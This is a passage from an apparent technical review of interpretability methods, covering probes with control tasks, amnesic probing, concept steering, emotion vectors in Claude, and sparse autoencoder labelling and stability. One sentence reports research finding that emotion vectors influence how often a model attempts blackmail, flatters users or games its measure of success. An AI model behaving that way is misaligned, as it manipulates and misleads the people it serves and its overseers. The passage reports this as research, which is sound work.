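The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate by 0.1 points, but it is almost as accurate on nonsense tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The untrained network, which combines ELMo's word vectors using random weights, comes within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on real tags. Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. But the second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher, which suggests that the probe relies less on word identity there.

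One problem with selectivity is that it depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe scores anywhere from 65% to 76% on the control task's random tags, depending on the activations, because some activations make word identity easier to read. Hewitt and Liang describe the control task as one that only the probe itself can learn, but these differences in score come from the activations.

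*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but it was the most selective on other tests in the same study.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag in the control task never changes, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. This measure reflects both how well the probe does and how much effort it needs, and it requires less tuning.

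The general lesson that a control should target the shortcut a particular probe could take has survived these objections, and word identity is only one such shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes beat their controls, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position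 alone cannot explain their performance.

### Information present and information used

A selective probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes can read linguistic properties that models encode even when their task does not require them. Much of the information in the input carries over into the activations, and nothing in particular makes the network remove what it doesn't need.

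To test whether a model uses certain information, one can remove it and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, Google's language model, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations. They then projected the activations onto the space at right angles to the directions the classifier had used, which erased the information the classifier relied on. A new classifier might find the property along other directions, so they repeated both steps until no linear classifier could beat always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time, a high figure because the word it had to predict was visible in the input.

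Removing directions does damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
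| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information does not make word prediction worse. Removing the broad part of speech lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about four. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.085), although six is a small sample.

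The method fails for the sixth property, the grammatical relation between words. Erasing it required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%. Elazar and colleagues then gave the model the removed property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. This fully restored word prediction for the broad part of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had erased other information too.

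The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether the words are hidden. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about where phrases end had a small effect, lowering performance by 1.5 points, against 0.4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues measured these effects at the final layer, and they suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier.

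During training, a concept can also become easier for a probe to read while next-word prediction becomes less sensitive to it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 linguistic properties on 19 snapshots of two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. To measure sensitivity, they calculated the share of the loss gradient that lay along the probe's directions. The gradient points to the changes in activation that would most affect next-word prediction. They compared this share with that of random directions and subtracted the corresponding figure for a control task. For parts of speech and several other properties, sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while the probe's selectivity kept rising until it levelled off. Sensitivity peaked before the fastest rise in selectivity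 for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger. A good probe score at the end of training therefore doesn't show how strongly next-word prediction depends on those directions at that point.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

If a probe's direction is the one the model uses for a concept, steering the model by adding that direction to its activations should make it express the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both concept detection and steering in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

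They took 500 concepts at each of four layers from the automatic labels of *Gemma Scope*'s SAE latents. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model served as negative examples. The test texts included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, the researchers gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions while adding the concept's direction. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

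| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. It detects concepts as well as the probe does and steers the model more than twice as well, although both use the same examples.

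This can happen because a probe can use any neuron that helps tell the examples apart, including neurons that only help cancel noise. Suppose a concept raises neuron 1 by one unit and does not affect neuron 2, while unrelated background shifts both neurons up or down by the same amount. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels the background, so the best probe direction is about (0.71, −0.71). Steering along it lowers neuron 2, which the concept never does. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes.

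Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for detecting and steering a concept and does well at both. For steering, however, asking the model to include the concept worked better than adding any direction.

A classifier that only counts words, without using Gemma's internals, scores 0.914 in the table, just 0.026 less than the probe. Knowing which words these texts contain is therefore enough to match most of the probe's success on them.

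The low scores for SAEs partly reflect how people chose and labelled the latents. In *AxBench*, choosing latents by their activity on the training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and relabel latents, which then steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in the original comparison. These results weaken the case against SAE directions, but the improvements depend on labelled examples, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

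### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger study of concept vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, on 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would not reflect differences unrelated to emotion.

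Several checks suggest that the vectors represent more than emotional vocabulary. The "desperate" vector makes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and prompts that imply an emotion without naming it activate the corresponding vector. In two prompts that differ only in the dose, a user reports having taken a painkiller and feeling great. The "terrified" vector is more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context.

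To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and computed an Elo rating for each activity, as for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to rate higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower (−0.74). They then added each of 35 emotion vectors at the tokens describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would then have a 77% chance with "blissful" added and a 15% chance with "hostile".

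More tellingly, across the emotion vectors, the better a vector's activation predicted the ratings, the more steering with it changed them (correlation 0.85). Arbitrary disturbance would not produce that pattern. The result does not show how steering changed the ratings, however. The researchers steered the words that describe the activities, so the vector may have changed how the model represented the activity, and the change in preference may have followed from that.

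Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also causally influence how often the model attempts blackmail, flatters users, or games the measure of success on a task, all of which matter for safety. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience.

Emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. They are not a record of the assistant's mood, though their name may suggest one. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a record by training a separate probe on dialogues in which characters felt, hid or did not express one of 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, where chance accuracy was 7%, the probe's accuracy was between 71% and 83% in four of the five conditions and 39% in the fifth. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the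 scores were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues, which the held-out test had not revealed.

### Tracing what makes a probe respond

Researchers can trace a probe's score back through the computation that produced it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It uses transcoders, relatives of the SAE that approximate the output of a model's nonlinear blocks as a sum of a few active features. Transcoders let researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to a later value, usually the model's score for the next token, and draw the result as a graph. Palit and colleagues used the probe's score instead, and call the method concept-targeted attribution.

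The probes were differences in means, trained on up to 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. At the layer where each score rose most steeply, their accuracy in Gemma was 90.0% for toxicity, 87.6% for reasoning, 88.2% for truthfulness and 80.1% for sentiment. For each prompt, the researchers drew one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. The table gives the probe's score in Gemma, with the share of prompts on which the predicted next token changed in brackets:

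| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 features found only in the probe's graph cuts the score by 60% but never changes the next token. Removing about 350 features found only in the token's graph always changes the token and barely affects the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text rely on separate circuits.

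"Largely separate" is a fairer description, because about as many features are shared as are exclusive to the probe, and removing the shared ones lowers the toxicity score slightly more than removing the exclusive ones. For truthfulness, the shared features account for most of the score. The method also creates part of the separation, because it counts a feature as token-only if it mattered to the token but not enough to the probe. Removing the relevant features when a model processes an insult may leave the next word unchanged but still alter the response a sentence later. The emotion study found that concept vectors affect behaviour, but it measured choices and longer responses in a different model, so the two results are compatible.

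The graphs are perhaps more useful for showing what the probes respond to. In the toxicity probe, two features from the first layer account for much of the signal, one active on insults to a person's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment appears on 87 of 100 prompts and is about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews. A feature in the reasoning graphs appears on 71 reasoning prompts and on none of the simple factual ones. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", a common form of question in the dataset that supplied the reasoning examples. One of the main features behind the truthfulness probe is active on place names, which fits a dataset with many false statements about cities and countries.

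All four probes are at least 80% accurate, but in three of them some of the strongest evidence comes from the kind of text in the dataset. This is the pinstripe problem again, which tracing shows inside the network. However, the tracing method can show only features that the transcoder separates.

Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They tested the prediction on layers left out of training, but neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features from the middle of the network onwards. The test layers were therefore very similar to the training layers, and the correlation may be lower for a new concept or model.

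### What a successful probe permits one to say

The toxicity probe supports the claim that a linear classifier at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B separates toxic sentences from polite rewordings of them with 90% accuracy. The rewordings keep the topic the same, so the probe can't separate them by topic. The claim is limited to that layer, model, type of classifier and kind of sentence pair, and the probe's accuracy on other text could be quite different.

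A concept that an early layer computes may remain readable in the residual stream many layers later, so reading toxicity at layer 22 does not show that the model computes it there. Palit and colleagues therefore chose the layer where the score rose fastest rather than the one with the highest accuracy.

It also doesn't rule out that the probe infers its answer from something else in the activations. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs that a language model represents the paths it does not take through a simple symbolic environment. An exploratory analysis showed that when only a few paths are possible, a probe that can read which one the model chose can infer the remaining one by elimination, even if the model never represented it. Sion then compared pairs of environments that had the same options and the same choice but differed in which unchosen path continued, and in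 some other details of the rules. Elimination no longer worked in this comparison, and accuracy was 52.1%, too close to the 50% expected from guessing to count as a detection.

When a probe fails to find a concept, the result applies only to that type of probe, at one place in the model, with a limited number of examples. It is not evidence that the model lacks the representation, as the Othello network showed.

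Researchers need to intervene on the direction to show that the model uses the concept, and they should report how much larger the effect is than that of a random direction. They also need to test the direction on text unlike the training examples before naming it after the concept. The probe for the assistant's mood passed every test on dialogue like its training examples but failed on text that was different.

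## Naming the features that a sparse autoencoder finds

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of latents without labels. These are too many to name by hand, so language models usually write the labels and also grade them.

### How a latent gets its label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a typical procedure:

1. They run the model on a large body of text and collect up to 15 of the passages on which the latent is most active.
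2. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, reads these passages and writes a short label, such as "sentiment terms".
3. They put together 100 test passages. The latent is active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they pick at random.
4. A second GPT-4o-mini reads the label and predicts, for each test passage, whether the latent is active.

The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. Other versions differ in the last step. In OpenAI's original 2023 method, the language model predicts how strongly a neuron will respond to each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In a cheaper version called fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The research group EleutherAI estimated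 that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Scores are usually well above chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average of 0.72 for SAEs with about 32,000 latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.839 for one of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurement five times with different random seeds and calculated that single scores for two SAEs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

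### What the score can miss

The label comes only from the examples that activate the latent most strongly. Anthropic's researchers have warned, in a passage that Ronge and colleagues quote, that a latent's weak activations may have other meanings. Testing the label on passages with a range of activation strengths helps reveal when it fits only those with the strongest activations.

Testing a label on active passages and random inactive ones does not help much when the label is too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on court citations, which occur in 0.1% of passages, and its label is "legal text", which fits 2% of passages. All 50 active test passages are legal text, so the judge gets them right. About one of the 50 random inactive passages is also legal text, so the judge gets 49 right, and the label scores 0.99. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the label fits 2,000 and the latent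 is active on only 100. Predicting that the latent is active wherever the label fits would therefore be right one time in 20. Legal passages without citations would show that the label is too broad, but a random sample contains hardly any.

The score also ignores what the latent does, so a latent could score 1.0 without affecting the model's output at all.

### Early results

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents and argued that the typical latent was interpretable. A forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, applied OpenAI's scoring method to the 70-million-weight model Pythia-70M and found that the SAE's latents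 scored higher than every baseline tested.

A year later, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Others responded to both concrete and abstract instances of a concept, such as code with security flaws and discussions of security flaws.

Bricken and colleagues had also trained an SAE on a copy of their small model with random weights. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes their findings. Many latents were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The rest were active on seemingly arbitrary text, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the tokens alone would.

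### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on much larger models. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
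- a model whose weights are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a model of the same kind that keeps the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that the same word never produces the same vector twice.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise version were close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits the earlier result from the one-layer model. The scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. In the one-billion-weight model, SAEs with a tiny dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed the activations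 much worse than the standard SAEs, but their labels scored about as well.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. If a layer multiplies it by any matrix W, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

An SAE can still find the amounts z₁ and z₂, which stay the same even though the directions have changed. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so this holds only approximately. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network kept the sparse structure of its input and seemed to make some inputs sparser. They leave open whether keeping sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

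Their examples from random networks include a latent in an untrained model that is active on the word "trainers", whether the passage is about coaches at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a randomised model, is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Each latent responds to the same string of letters, and the network has not processed its meaning. In the trained model, by comparison, one latent is active on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

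To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that spreads its activity over many tokens has a high entropy. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and stayed lower in the random ones. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels, but the trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

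Those latents are the best evidence in the study that SAEs pick up something the model learned. A commenter in the forum thread says that single-token latents are the easiest to label because "active on this token" is a simple rule. The commenter also cites a latent that tracks position in the text, and says that no SAE would find one like it in a random transformer. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. They object to the average score, which counts a latent for "trainers" as much as a latent for economic development.

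### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder vectors start out random and can move a limited distance. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, must stay at 0.8 or more.
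- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations excite each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual measures reflect how well an SAE finds the model's real features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these versions. The researchers trained all of them on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and on one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072.

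The researchers compared the SAEs on four measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Interpretability is the automated score. For sparse probing, they pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, and test how well a linear classifier detects the concept from that latent alone. For causal editing, they swap latent values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan and still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

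In the headline comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best restricted version for each measure. The table has the separate results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
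|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on everything. The interpretability and editing results come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing result comes from the frozen decoder. For this table, the researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions are not completely random.

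The soft-frozen decoder leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can point that component anywhere. A latent could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature unrelated to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter limits. At 0.95, which leaves a free component of 0.31, causal editing fell only to 0.681 and sparse probing to 0.637. Much of the performance therefore survives with less room to learn.

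The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for labels, because the interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder versions have a fully trained encoder, so it is less surprising that language models can label their latents. The frozen encoder fell far short of the ordinary SAE, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, whereas the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90. It is still concerning that so many latents in a random encoder get a respectable label.

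Sparse probing and causal editing also have problems as measures. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so even random latents do well on sparse probing. The causal editing score has a high floor because an edit that changes nothing gets 0 for the target fact and close to 1 for the others, or about 0.5 on average. One frozen version on Llama-3-8B failed to train at all, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the close scores there are weak evidence about how the versions compare.

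Across all models and layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training the whole SAE helps, but much less than one would expect if these measures tracked the discovery of real features.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them in varying amounts. The SAEs were set to match the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. A feature counts as recovered here if some decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it.

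In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. The explained variance of these three was still about 0.67.

In the second version, feature frequencies were more like those in real text, with the most common features present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

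An SAE can rebuild activations well without the right features because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap a great deal, and many different combinations add up to nearly the same point. Rare features also contribute little to the average error, so training does little to make the SAE learn them. This matters for audits because an auditor may well be looking for a rare feature.

The artificial problem may have more interference between features than real networks do, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that real networks would only be harder because their features are correlated. When k random features of equal strength are active in n dimensions, the interference on any one of them is typically about √(k/n) of its strength. That is 0.45 for 20 features in 100 dimensions, and it would be 0.26 for 160 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The exact recovery rates therefore probably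 do not carry over to language models. The ranking of the SAEs probably does not either, since on real activations restricted TopK SAEs came as close to the ordinary one as the other types did.

### Whether the metrics or the features are at fault

The forum thread's title compares the random-transformer result to a well-known study in which brain-imaging methods found activity in a dead salmon. Several commenters thought the comparison overblown. One blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse on close inspection. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

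Independent evidence indicates that some of the metrics are bad. Chanin tested a standard set of them, SAEBench, on SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. One metric, meant to measure how well an SAE removes a misleading correlation, ranked a perfect SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. Sparse probing did better, and its scores rose with the share of true structure that the SAE had found. But with 16 latents, its scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish SAEs well. Almost every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

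The automated interpretability score is the measure people rely on most for naming latents. Chanin could not check it against known answers in this way, and nobody else can, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

Bad metrics explain why random and trained versions can score alike, but they do not show that the trained latents are good. The artificial test found missing features by comparing directions, without using any of the disputed metrics. A high score for a named latent should count for more if the latent is active on many different words and scores well above a latent with the same entropy from a random network.

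### Checking individual latents by hand

Ronge and colleagues examined the kind of latents that made SAEs famous. They tried to repeat Anthropic's 2024 demonstrations, using SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B because Claude's internals are not public.

Some labels, including abstract ones, matched how their latents behaved. A latent labelled as expressions of regret and sadness is active on "grief" and "sorrow". When the researchers amplified it, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. Amplifying another latent, labelled as phrases like "would have", made the model give hypothetical answers even to a prompt about photosynthesis.

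Other labels named a concept, but the latent responds to a string of letters. The latent labelled "references to coffee", for example, is also active on "coffin". Another, labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", is also active on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is also active on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word from a text about camera settings. These latents resemble the "Stark" latent from the random network, although this model is fully trained. The usual test would rarely catch the mistake, because few of its random passages mention coffins or morsels.

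Labels are also a poor guide to the differences between latents. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted it best, then compared how active all five latents were on them. The latent with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five cases. Across all 32 layers, they found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their label. Three have the same label, "references to coffee", but respond to different words and change the output differently.

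Some of these hand-picked cases could be fixed with a better label, such as "words containing coff" for the coffin latent. The labels of the five coffee latents are harder to fix because they imply distinctions the latents may not make. Someone who wanted to remove mentions of coffee from the model's output could not tell from the labels which latent to choose, or whether one would be enough.

### Training the same SAE twice

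Even an accurate label may describe a feature that exists in only one SAE. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same latent in the other SAE.

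By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two smaller ones for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Adding more SAEs to the comparison increased the share of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found that small ReLU SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents.

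Unshared latents had lower scores on average, but some had very good labels. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A latent can therefore score highly even if another run does not find it, and any one SAE probably misses many features that people could name.

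Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 30%, but these SAEs were smaller and the researchers compared only decoder vectors, which makes a match easier. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

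Removing stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose unequal numbers because the stable latents were active more than twice as often, on 0.44% of tokens against 0.18%. The labels also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could tell which group a latent belonged to from its label alone with 88% accuracy. A label about fragments of words therefore suggests that the latent may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

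Unstable latents are more than noise, however, because as a group they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though each one rarely reappears. Two SAEs may divide that region into different latents, just as two people can describe the same tabletop with different but equally valid pairs of axes. If so, the region is a property of the language model, but the boundaries between latents and the names they receive depend on the run.

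One remedy is to keep only the latents that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents drifted towards less stable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

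Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, rather than as a list of the features the model really uses. They suggest that each resulting category can be divided further, in a hierarchy.

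## Why deep networks might learn a hierarchy of intermediate concepts

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for features after training. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a training procedure can learn and from how much data, gives a reason to expect such features. A complex answer is often much easier to learn through intermediate answers than in one step, so a deep network that learns it efficiently may have learned the intermediate ones on the way. This argument concerns features that later layers build from earlier ones. Taxonomies may arise separately, from word statistics.

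### Recognising a car in one step or two

Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph shows a car. Let +1 mean that something is present and −1 that it is absent. "Car" is +1 if at least two of three parts (wheel, window and door) are present, and each part is +1 if at least two of its own three cues are present. For a wheel, these might be a dark ring, a round outline and a hub. The majority of three values is

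maj(a, b, c) = (a + b + c − abc) / 2

This polynomial has degree 3 because its longest product, abc, has three inputs. To write "car" directly in terms of the nine cues, we substitute three such polynomials into a fourth. The resulting polynomial has degree 9 because it includes a product of all nine cues.

A learner starts with no information about which inputs matter. With 100 inputs, there are about 1.9 trillion possible products of nine different inputs, but only 161,700 products of three. A learner that finds the parts first only needs products of at most three factors.

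These figures exaggerate the advantage, because a classifier only has to get the sign right. The sum a + b + c has the same sign as the majority, so each of the two steps needs only degree 1. Adding the three polynomials for the parts gives the right sign for "car", so degree 3 is enough for the single step. The comparison is then 161,700 products against 100 inputs, and the gap widens with each further level.

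Working in two steps also requires some information about the parts. Someone might label them, or the learner might use their correlation with the final answer. If the cues are random, each part agrees with the "car" label 75% of the time, and each cue agrees with it 62.5% of the time.

### Learning from labels at every level

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, relies on labels for the parts. The setting has n labels, arranged in nested sets

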